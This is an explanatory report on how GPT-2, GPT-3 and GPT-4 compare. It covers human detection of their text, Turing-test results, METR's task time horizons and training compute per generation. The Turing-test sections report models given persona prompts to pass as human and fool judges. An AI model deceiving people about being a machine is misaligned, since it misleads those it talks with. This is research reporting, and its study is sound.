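In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) asked judges whether a person or a computer had written a passage. The computer's passages came from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about half the size of the full model, and the human passages were ordinary web text. Judges saw 16 tokens and guessed, then saw twice as much and guessed again, up to 192 tokens, or roughly 130 words.

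People's accuracy rose with the length of the excerpt. On very short excerpts, most mistakes were machine text judged to be human. Accuracy also depended heavily on who was judging. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, were right about 50% of the time even on the longest passages, and over 70% of their "definitely" votes were for "human". University students who had gone through ten examples as a group were right 71.4% of the time, and the best of them reached 85% or more.

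The result also depended on how the program chose each token. A language model only supplies probabilities, and Ippolito and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- **Plain sampling** picks any token in the vocabulary at random, in proportion to its probability.
- **Top-k sampling** picks only from the k most likely tokens, here 40.
- **Nucleus sampling** picks from the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, here 96%.

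The students were right 71% of the time with plain sampling, 77% with nucleus sampling and 64% with top-k. A detection program did best on top-k text, where the students did worst, at 88%. Unlikely words produce odd phrases and contradictions that people notice. Top-k sampling avoids those words but overuses common ones, a statistical pattern that software detects well. The sampling method, which is separate from training, therefore changed human accuracy by up to 13 points on the same model.

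Results from other GPT-2 experiments varied even more widely. In *Show, Write, and Retrieve* (2021), Mechanical Turk workers were right 73.6% of the time when judging whether a news article came from a person or from a full-size GPT-2 with extra training on news. In *Identifying Automatically Generated Headlines using Transformers* (2020), people judged only headlines, which give a reader very little to go on. They scored close to chance, about 35 percentage points below a detection program that got 85.7% right.

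### GPT-3 reaches the limit

OpenAI ran its own detection test when it introduced GPT-3. Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com and had models write articles of about 200 words for them. Each model first saw three real news articles as examples. Software selected and formatted the output, so nobody could pick the best samples. About 80 Americans per model then said whether a person or a machine had written each article. They could also answer "I don't know", which didn't count towards accuracy.

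As a check that readers were paying attention, one group read articles from a deliberately bad control model, which had 160 million parameters, was given no example articles and had extra randomness in its output. This group got 86% right.

| Model's parameters | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 160 million (bad control) | 86% |
| 125 million | 76% |
| 350 million | 61% |
| 760 million | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
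| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% |

The 95% interval for GPT-3 was 49% to 54%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy did not fall at every step, but each figure has a margin of error of three or four points, and the overall decline is clear.

The test didn't include GPT-2, but it did include the 1.3-billion-parameter model used as its stand-in for the benchmark scores. From that model to GPT-3, readers' accuracy fell 10 points while compute rose 2.1 orders of magnitude. If accuracy had kept falling at the same rate per order of magnitude, readers would have been guessing after less than another half an order of magnitude. GPT-4's training used about 1.8 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3's, so the test would have stopped being able to measure improvement well before GPT-4.

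Accuracy varied a lot between articles. Only 12% of the answers were right for GPT-3's most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, compared with 61% for its least convincing one, in which the actor Joaquin Phoenix argues about a tuxedo. Readers who were only guessing would have got about half right, so those who read the Methodist article saw something in it that they associated with human writing.

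Longer GPT-3 articles were no easier to identify. In a test using 12 Reuters stories and generated articles of about 500 words, readers' accuracy was again 52% for GPT-3's articles, compared with 88% for the control model's. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3 began to lose coherence and contradict itself over sufficiently long passages, so readers might have been able to identify a much longer text.

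Clark and colleagues collected 50 human texts of each of three kinds: stories that begin "Once upon a time", local news and recipes. They had GPT-2 and GPT-3 each write 50 more of each kind, with the same prompts and sampling settings. The passages were about 100 words long, and 780 Mechanical Turk workers judged five each.

| Kind of writing | Accuracy with GPT-2 | Accuracy with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
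| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| News | 57% | 51% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% |
| All | 57.9% | 49.9% |

Readers' accuracy fell most on stories, where a writer has the most freedom. Recipes left the models little room to differ, since a recipe has to use the listed ingredients and end in the named dish. Even on GPT-2's recipes, readers did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin.

Readers guessed that a human had written GPT-3's passages about two times in three. Their confidence barely changed from GPT-2 to GPT-3, though their accuracy did. In a sample of their explanations, nearly twice as many comments were about form, such as spelling or tone, as about content. Readers cited spelling mistakes as a sign of both human and machine writing. One reader of a GPT-3 story thought a machine wouldn't understand a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son.

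Clark and colleagues then tried to train 1,170 new readers to recognise GPT-3's writing. Written advice on what to look for raised accuracy to 52%, three practice texts with the answers explained raised it to 55%, and three side-by-side pairs raised it to 53%. Only the gain from the practice texts was statistically significant overall, and it wasn't significant for any single kind of writing. Ippolito's students had improved much more after ten examples, but they were judging text from a weaker model and may have been more motivated than crowd workers.

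### GPT-4 in conversation

A conversation is a harder test than a passage because the judge can ask follow-up questions. Alan Turing proposed such a test in 1950. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran three versions of it, two on GPT-4 and one on later models.

For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) built a public website where a judge chatted with one partner for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was a person. Almost 2,000 people took part, and the analysis covered 4,730 conversations. Judges correctly identified real people 66% of the time and mistook ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for a person 22% of the time.

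GPT-4's result ranged from 6% to 49.7%, depending on the prompt. The best prompt told it to act as a sassy young person who typed in lowercase, made spelling mistakes, was bad at maths and knew no foreign languages. It worked by hiding much of what the exams had measured. The same prompt scored only 30% with a slightly lower randomness setting, though over just 80 games.

No version of GPT-3.5 beat ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. The best GPT-3.5 prompt reached 20%. GPT-3.5 passed exams and wrote computer programs, so the test can't be a general measure of ability.

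*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) repeated the experiment under tighter control. The study randomly divided 500 paid participants into five groups, and each person played once. One group acted as the human partners, and the other four questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person. Judges thought their partner was human 54% of the time for GPT-4 (95% interval 44% to 63%), 50% for GPT-3.5, 22% for ELIZA and 67% for real people.

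Jones and Bergen decided in advance that GPT-4 would pass if judges were no better than chance at identifying it and clearly better than chance at identifying ELIZA. It passed, but the rule covers only conversations with machines, and a judge who called every partner human would let any machine pass. Judges called real people human 67% of the time, significantly more often than they called GPT-4 human (54%). If half the partners had been people and half GPT-4, judges with these habits would have been right (67 + 46)/2 = 56.5% of the time, so they could distinguish GPT-4 from a person only slightly better than chance.

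Judges cited style, such as spelling and tone, for 43% of their verdicts, social or emotional impressions for 24%, and knowledge or reasoning for only 10%. The few who asked about logic or maths were right in 78% of their games, but they may have been better judges to begin with.

The third test used Turing's original arrangement, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5, OpenAI's early-2025 successor to GPT-4, as the human in 73% of games when it was given a persona prompt, according to the summary of Turing-test research in *Who are you?* (2026). UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes this as the first rigorous test of large language models with Turing's method.

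As with GPT-3's article about the Methodists, a result this far from 50% means judges noticed a difference between the partners but drew the wrong conclusion about which one was the machine.

The persona accounted for a lot of this. In the same three-way test, judges picked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the human only 21% of the time when it had no persona. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a different experiment in which people took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after five minutes of conversation. How often the same model passes for human can thus depend on the prompt and the format of the test.

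### Judges learn

The judges' experience affects the result, sometimes more than switching to a newer model does. In the 2023 Turing test, judges became more accurate at identifying both people and machines with every game, and those who knew more about language models did better. In the 2024 test, judges who had such knowledge or often used chatbots did not do measurably better, but each judge had only one five-minute conversation and got no feedback.

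Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that experience with chatbots has a very large effect on how well people recognize machine writing. The study used 300 non-fiction articles, some written by people and some by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-pro, all better models than the original GPT-4. Five people who often used chatbots for writing, but had no special training, voted on each article. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300, even though some of the machine text had been paraphrased or reworked to sound more human.

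Majority voting improves accuracy too little to explain that result. If five judges are each right 58% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 65% of the time. For the majority to be wrong only once in 300 times, each judge would have to be right about 93% of the time. The articles were also longer than a headline or a 100-word story, which gave the judges more evidence.

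The judges relied heavily on particular words, along with subtler features. This suggests one reason a better model might be easier to detect. GPT-2 and GPT-3, as base models, imitate the text in the prompt. Post-training gives a chatbot a consistent style of its own, which regular users learn to recognise. A judge who had never used a chatbot would have no reason to find that style suspicious.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people identified AI-written self-descriptions only 50–52% of the time. It also cites a poetry study in which readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such research, includes a test in which 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Ordinary readers did no better with fiction, according to the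 Arizona Daily Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test run in Finnish. The researchers expected the language and culture to be difficult for the model. Judges got 17 of 36 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and left three undecided. That is close to chance, but the sample is small. Judges with a true accuracy of 60% would get 17 or fewer of the 33 decided verdicts right about one time in five.

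Judges' expectations also affect the human baseline. In Jones and Bergen's tests, judges took about a third of real people for machines. People are easy to recognise when chatbots are obviously bad, but as judges come to expect more from machines, they should start to suspect more people of being machines. The score that counts as "human" then falls even if the models stay the same.

### Which results can be compared?

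The safest comparisons come from experiments that gave two models the same task. To make the Turing tests comparable with the reading tests, the table converts their results, in the same way as above, to the accuracy a judge would have if half the conversation partners were people.

| Experiment | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, 100-word passages | GPT-2: 57.9% | GPT-3: 49.9% |
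| Brown and colleagues, 200-word news | GPT-2 stand-in: 62% | GPT-3: 52% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2023, best prompts | GPT-3.5: 73% | GPT-4: 58% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024, one prompt | GPT-3.5: 58.5% | GPT-4: 56.5% |

The first two rows show similar results from two teams that used different readers and different texts. In both, untrained readers were 8 to 10 points less accurate with GPT-3 than with GPT-2, which left them only slightly better than guessing. On passages like these, GPT-4 could therefore be much better than GPT-3 without the test showing any gain.

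GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 in the 2023 Turing test, but in the 2024 test the difference was no longer statistically significant. Between the tests, OpenAI updated GPT-3.5, and Jones and Bergen revised the prompt and replaced volunteers with paid participants who played only once. The judges' inexperience in 2024 doesn't explain the change on its own, because even in judges' first games in 2023, no GPT-3.5 prompt scored above 26%. But the 2023 figures for GPT-3.5 come from few games, 79 for its best prompt, because the website matched judges more often with the more successful chatbots.

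The sequence of tests also has a gap between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The reading tests end with GPT-3 as a base model, while the Turing tests begin with GPT-3.5 as a chatbot playing a role. GPT-3's 52% and GPT-3.5's 73% don't mean that the later model wrote worse, because people in the reading tests had only a finished passage to judge, while those in the Turing tests could ask questions.

A test with experienced readers might separate the models no better than one where everyone guesses. Russell's judges caught nearly all the machine-written text, so similar judges might detect every chatbot's text nearly 100% of the time. A useful test would need judges of intermediate skill, the same mix of short and long texts for every model, and a fixed rule for prompts and sampling.

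## How long a task could each model complete?

With a 50% success rate, GPT-2 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 seconds, GPT-3 could complete 9-second tasks, and GPT-4 could complete tasks of about 5 minutes. METR published these figures in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), and has since lowered GPT-4's figure to 3.5 minutes. On either figure, task length grew roughly a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

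Kwa and colleagues call this measure the 50% time horizon. Unlike a benchmark score, it isn't capped at 100%, and it is expressed in ordinary units of time. But the figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3 rest almost entirely on 66 very short questions, and the figure for GPT-4 depends on which people METR timed.

### How METR measures a horizon

The original study used 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems, each set at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, called Software Atomic Actions, for the study. Each is a single question that takes a person 1 to 30 seconds.

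For example, picking out the shell script from four file names takes about 3 seconds, and looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes.

METR then worked in three steps:

1. **Time people.** Professionals with about five years' experience attempted the longer tasks, in the same computer environment as the models. METR's own staff answered the short questions. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 5 and 20 minutes give 10. The study drew on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks METR had no usable times, so researchers estimated the length.
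2. **Run the models.** Each model attempted each task about eight times. On the longer tasks it worked inside a simple agent scaffold. A program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. **Fit a curve.** For each model, METR fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% success on very short tasks to 0% on very long ones.

The formula for the curve is:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

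Here p is the model's chance of success and t is how long the task takes a person. The fitted parameters are h, the model's 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%.

Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. A fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that slope and a horizon of 5.4 minutes, the original figure for GPT-4, the curve gives these chances:

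| Time the task takes a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 88% |
| 65 seconds | 80% |
| 5.4 minutes | 50% |
| 54 minutes | 12% |

The fit also weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of similar tasks in its group, so four near-identical tasks count as two.

A model with a 50% chance of completing tasks of a given length can do some of them nearly every time and others almost never. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians, reports that a model's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail 83% of the time. If the runs were independent, that share would be about 60%.

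### The ratio between the models

The table gives each model's original horizon and its success rates on METR's two main groups of tasks. None of the four completed any RE-Bench problem. The horizons of the three older models, to the nearest tenth of a second, come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data.

| Model | 50% horizon | Short questions | HCAST tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
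| GPT-2 | 2.4 seconds | 40% | not run |
| GPT-3 (stand-in) | 8.9 seconds | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 (stand-in) | 36.3 seconds | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 98% | 23% |

GPT-4's horizon was 135 times GPT-2's, or 2.1 OOMs. With the revised figure of 3.5 minutes, it was 88 times GPT-2's, or 1.9 OOMs. Kwa and colleagues round GPT-2's horizon to 2 seconds in their text, which gives ratios of about 160 and 105. METR's 95% intervals for GPT-4 are 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for the original figure and 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for the revised one. Together, they allow a ratio from 40 to about 260, not counting any uncertainty in GPT-2's horizon.

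The horizon therefore doubled every 7 to 7.6 months between February 2019 and March 2023. That is close to the trend for all the leading models from 2019 to 2025, which Kwa and colleagues at METR estimated doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

The horizon grew fairly steadily over time but not relative to compute. From GPT-2 to GPT-3 it grew less than fourfold, while physical compute grew about a hundredfold. From GPT-3 to GPT-4 the horizon grew 24- to 36-fold, while compute grew 68-fold. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore came with roughly a doubling of the horizon in the first step and a six- or sevenfold increase in the second.

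Post-training probably explains part of the difference, because METR tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 as base models but tested GPT-4 after post-training. METR's earlier agent tests showed that GPT-4's base model would have done far worse.

### How METR scored the older models

METR first tried to measure the trend with HCAST and RE-Bench alone. Those tasks were far too hard for any model before GPT-4, so the data covered only two years and included only two models from 2023. METR wrote the short questions to extend the trend back to 2019.

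The questions cover five kinds of small step in a programmer's work. In three, the model picks from a list which of four files probably contains a password, which team should investigate an alert, or what to do about a request. In the other two, it fills in one word of code or solves a simple arithmetic problem. METR wrote the questions without seeing how any model did on them, and dropped five of the original 71 because more than one person had failed them.

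Guessing raises a weak model's score on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that knew a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%, which is exactly GPT-2's score. GPT-2 probably knew somewhat more than a fifth, because the words and sums are much harder to guess than multiple-choice answers. METR's formula does not correct for guessing. Kwa and colleagues wrote that this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change their results. That is reasonable for a trend fitted to a dozen models, but GPT-2 is one of the two endpoints of this jump. Correcting for guessing would shorten its horizon and make the jump larger. METR did make this correction when it later applied the method to multiple-choice tests in other subjects.

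GPT-2 never attempted the agent tasks because it can take in too little text to work in METR's scaffold. Kwa and colleagues gave it a zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task because the far more capable GPT-3 also scored zero, and found that leaving out these assumed scores made a negligible difference. The assumption is safe, but it means that GPT-2's horizon depends only on the short questions.

GPT-3 did score zero, though partly because it had trouble with the format. The scaffold requires each command to be inside a particular kind of tag. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, GPT-3 left out the tags even after being reminded to use them, so none of its commands ran.

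The "GPT-3" in these tests was also a substitute. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had advertised as performing equally well, and plotted their scores at the originals' release dates. If a substitute was better than the model it replaced, the split of the gain between the two steps is wrong, but the ratio of GPT-4 to GPT-2 is unaffected.

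Another weakness is that METR has few tasks of intermediate length. Most of the short questions take people 2 to 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes. GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds falls in this gap, and GPT-4's is near the gap's upper edge. GPT-4 got 98% of the short questions right but completed only 23% of the HCAST tasks, so its estimated horizon depends on how the curve connects the two groups.

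The gap also weakens a defence that Kwa and colleagues offer for their trend. They argue that errors in the horizons are highly correlated, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together without changing the growth rate. But GPT-2's horizon comes from the short questions, while GPT-4's depends heavily on the longer tasks. If the short questions were unusually easy, GPT-2's horizon would rise much more than GPT-4's, and the measured jump would be too small.

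Kwa and colleagues checked the early points against the later ones. On HCAST and RE-Bench alone, the horizons of models from 2023 to 2025 doubled every 172 days. Projecting that rate back from GPT-4's original figure gives GPT-2 a horizon of 0.8 seconds, a third of the measured value. The two values come from entirely different tasks, so agreement within a factor of three is decent support for the early points.

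### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026 METR published new estimates based on 228 tasks. It had added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and updated 53 others. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for the November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, which left the two almost equal.

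METR also moved its tests to different software, called Inspect, which can change a score. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes under the old software and 6.0 under Inspect. The software change cannot explain why the original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, because METR ran that model on the new tasks with the old software, before OpenAI shut it down. That fall came from the change of tasks and from chance.

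METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because the models would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold, so the ratio of 88 compares a new figure for GPT-4 with an old one for GPT-2. A rerun would probably have changed GPT-2's figure very little, because the new suite still has 66 short questions and GPT-2 would have failed the added tasks.

When METR joins its old figures for the three early models to the new ones, the time horizon still doubles every 196 days overall. But the new estimates shorten the doubling time after 2023 from 165 days to 131. Projected back from GPT-4, the faster rate would give GPT-2 a horizon of less than a tenth of a second, too short to read a question. Either progress was slower before GPT-4 than after it, or the short questions make GPT-2 look better than it was, and these data cannot show which.

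### A fitting mistake and a flat stretch

In March 2026 METR reported a mistake in its curve fitting. The code included regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The penalty on β made every curve shallower than the data justified.

The mistake made the horizons of weak models too short and those of strong models too long. A weak model fails most of its tasks, so its curve has to be low over most of the data, and a shallower curve is low enough only if it crosses 50% earlier. A strong model succeeds at most tasks, so a shallower curve has to cross 50% later to stay high enough. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons by less.

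GPT-2 is the weakest model in the series, so the penalty probably made its horizon too short and the jump too large. Not allowing for guessing has the opposite effect, and METR's note does not show which effect is larger.

METR's note also compared the logistic curve with several alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks. The alternatives lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35% and affected most other models less. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian started from that version and put GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes.

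The human times are also noisy. METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. This noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before late 2025. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, reached a similar conclusion. It carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts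 raised them by 28–47%.

Nguyen and Fithian found a more awkward problem for GPT-4. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 models, which predicted results on left-out tasks better on all 12 of their measures. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is barely harder for these models than a 4-minute one.

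GPT-4's horizon falls in that flat stretch, where a small change in ability can change the horizon a lot. So the cut from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes may correspond to a very small difference in ability. Some of the new estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

The flat stretch also means that equal ratios in task length are not equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4 lies below 2 minutes, where their curve is steeper, so the jump is not just an effect of the flat stretch.

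### Whose time?

A model's time horizon depends on whose completion times are used to measure the length of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues tested this with five problems from one of their own software projects. The project's maintainers, who knew the code, solved them 5 to 18 times faster than contractors who had never seen it. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that was not good enough to use.

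They also gave the problems to three later models. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. The easiest problem for the maintainers, adding simple comments to ten files, took them less than 5 minutes, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts. Kwa and colleagues inferred that a horizon is best read as the time a task would take someone new to the project.

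If the same factors applied to GPT-4, its original 5.4 minutes of work for a newcomer would take an insider 18 to 65 seconds. This correction is probably too large, because METR designed most of its tasks to need little background knowledge.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. Its time estimates are for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 1.2 minutes on these bugs, compared with 8.6 minutes on METR's own tasks. For the bugs rated quickest to fix, the estimates average about 4 minutes, but four contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

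Such differences change the ratio because they affect GPT-2 and GPT-4 unequally. METR's staff answered the short questions used to estimate GPT-2's horizon, and they were timed only while reading each question and choosing an answer. Contractors did the longer tasks that help determine GPT-4's horizon. In recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing that time would shorten GPT-4's horizon by a factor of 1.3 to 4 and leave GPT-2's unchanged, which would lower the ratio by 0.1 to 0.6 OOMs.

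Other errors make the estimates too low. METR based each task's length only on successful attempts, which favours fast people and makes hard tasks look shorter. METR also did little to get the best out of GPT-4. It spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adapting its scaffold to each of two later models, but ran most other models on the same scaffold with minimal changes. In 12 of 31 failed runs, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, which a better scaffold might have prevented.

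### What a horizon does and does not claim

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current estimates, addresses common misreadings of time horizons. A 5-minute horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model can work, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A long list of short tasks also doesn't count as one long task, so GPT-2's horizon would still be 2 seconds if it answered a million 2-second questions.

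The claim covers self-contained software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can grade, but everyday work is messier. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of difficulty, such as unclear goals, a changing environment or irreversible mistakes. The average task had 3.2 of them, whereas writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Among tasks of the same length, each additional one lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points. Models still showed similar improvement over time on the messier tasks.

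The length of the horizon can be completely different outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and found similar exponential growth. In some domains, though, even mid-2025 models could replace people only for seconds to minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. No one has measured GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 together in another field, so the hundredfold increase applies only to software.

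In some fields the method may not work at all, because it relies on the time a task takes people being a good guide to how difficult it is for models. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak link between the two for tasks that involve understanding video. They also cite a separate study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak link across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

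Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises how people use the results. Researchers and businesspeople share the chart widely, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work, which includes much more than software tasks with checkable answers.

METR has begun to test that boundary in its latest update, published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

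## Is one model generation a fixed step in compute?

The step was roughly fixed up to GPT-4, but not after it. A common rule of thumb is that each whole-number GPT version uses about 100 times more physical training compute than the last, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 fit that rule. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems to have used hundreds of times less compute than it would have under the rule.

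### Two steps and two rules

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) treats the hundredfold step as OpenAI's historical pattern and GPT-5 as the exception, but that pattern is based on only two ratios. GPT-3 used 78 or 163 times as much compute as GPT-2, depending on the estimate for GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 68 times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI achieved these increases largely in ways it could not repeat, first by moving to a much larger existing cluster and then by training for far longer.

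People often extend the rule to half numbers. If a whole number means 100 times the compute, half a number means 10 times, because two tenfold increases multiply to 100.

Some forecasters count effective compute instead and put each generation at about 500 times the one before. That is near the top of the range for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The total increase over those two generations was 50,000 to 300,000 times, or about 220 to 550 times per generation.

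The two rules agree if better algorithms add a factor of five per generation, and they diverge when a generation takes longer. If algorithms improve threefold a year for three years, they gain a factor of 27, and a developer needs only about 19 times as many FLOP to complete a 500-fold step. Under the 100-times rule, the same model would be less than two-thirds of a generation ahead.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5

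OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-3.5 or any later flagship model. The usual figure for GPT-3.5, a tenth of GPT-4's compute, fits the half-number rule exactly. But that figure is a guess by Davidson and colleagues, and anyone who knew the naming pattern would probably have guessed the same, so the match is weak evidence for the rule.

Epoch AI estimates from test scores that GPT-4 Turbo used 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10^25, or 1.05 and 1.8 times GPT-4's total. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating compute to score among models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that matched the unknown model's score. It then took the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by a factor of 5. The estimates also can't show whether compute and ability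 still rise together, because the method assumes that they do.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, bases estimates on the chips that developers had at the time. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) implies about 2 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4o, five times Epoch AI's figure and about nine times GPT-4's total. It is also well above the range of 1 to 5 × 10^25 that Epoch AI used when it estimated OpenAI's spending. If Nesov is right, OpenAI increased compute by nearly half a generation while keeping the number 4 in the model's name.

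GPT-4.5, from February 2025, reportedly used about ten times GPT-4's compute, as the rule would suggest. Epoch AI's table lists 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times GPT-4's total, but that figure is also estimated from test scores. If it were five times too low, the true total would be 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the tenfold report could still be right.

The name GPT-4.5 fits the rule partly by accident. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had been working for more than 18 months on a project officially called GPT-5 and code-named Orion, according to the LifeArchitect page *GPT-5*. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) that he believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. If the results had been better, OpenAI might have released the same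 model as GPT-5, with ten times GPT-4's compute.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. That began to change in September 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and developers use reinforcement learning to reward the chains that lead to good answers.

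Epoch AI argues that this made post-training a much better use of money. It supposes that OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the pretraining would have cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would have cost $4 million and helped at least as much. By Epoch AI's estimate, the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. The whole run would then cost $22 million instead of $202 million.

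The new methods let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with less compute. Applying them to a model of GPT-4.5's size could have given both gains, but Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't have time. Reinforcement learning means running the model over huge numbers of practice tasks, which is slower and more expensive with a large model. It also takes many experiments and a supply of well-designed tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and then released the result.

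OpenAI has not confirmed this account, but the shortage of chips makes it more plausible. In comments to Transformer, You said that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 and also had to serve its users. That run would have been only about half the size the rule requires, since 100 times GPT-4's compute is 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP. You's estimate for a full hundredfold step was 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for months.

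He also thought it unrealistic to train a model 100 times larger every two years, because capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. Doing so every three years would require capacity to grow roughly fivefold each year, about the rate at which the largest language-model runs have grown since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

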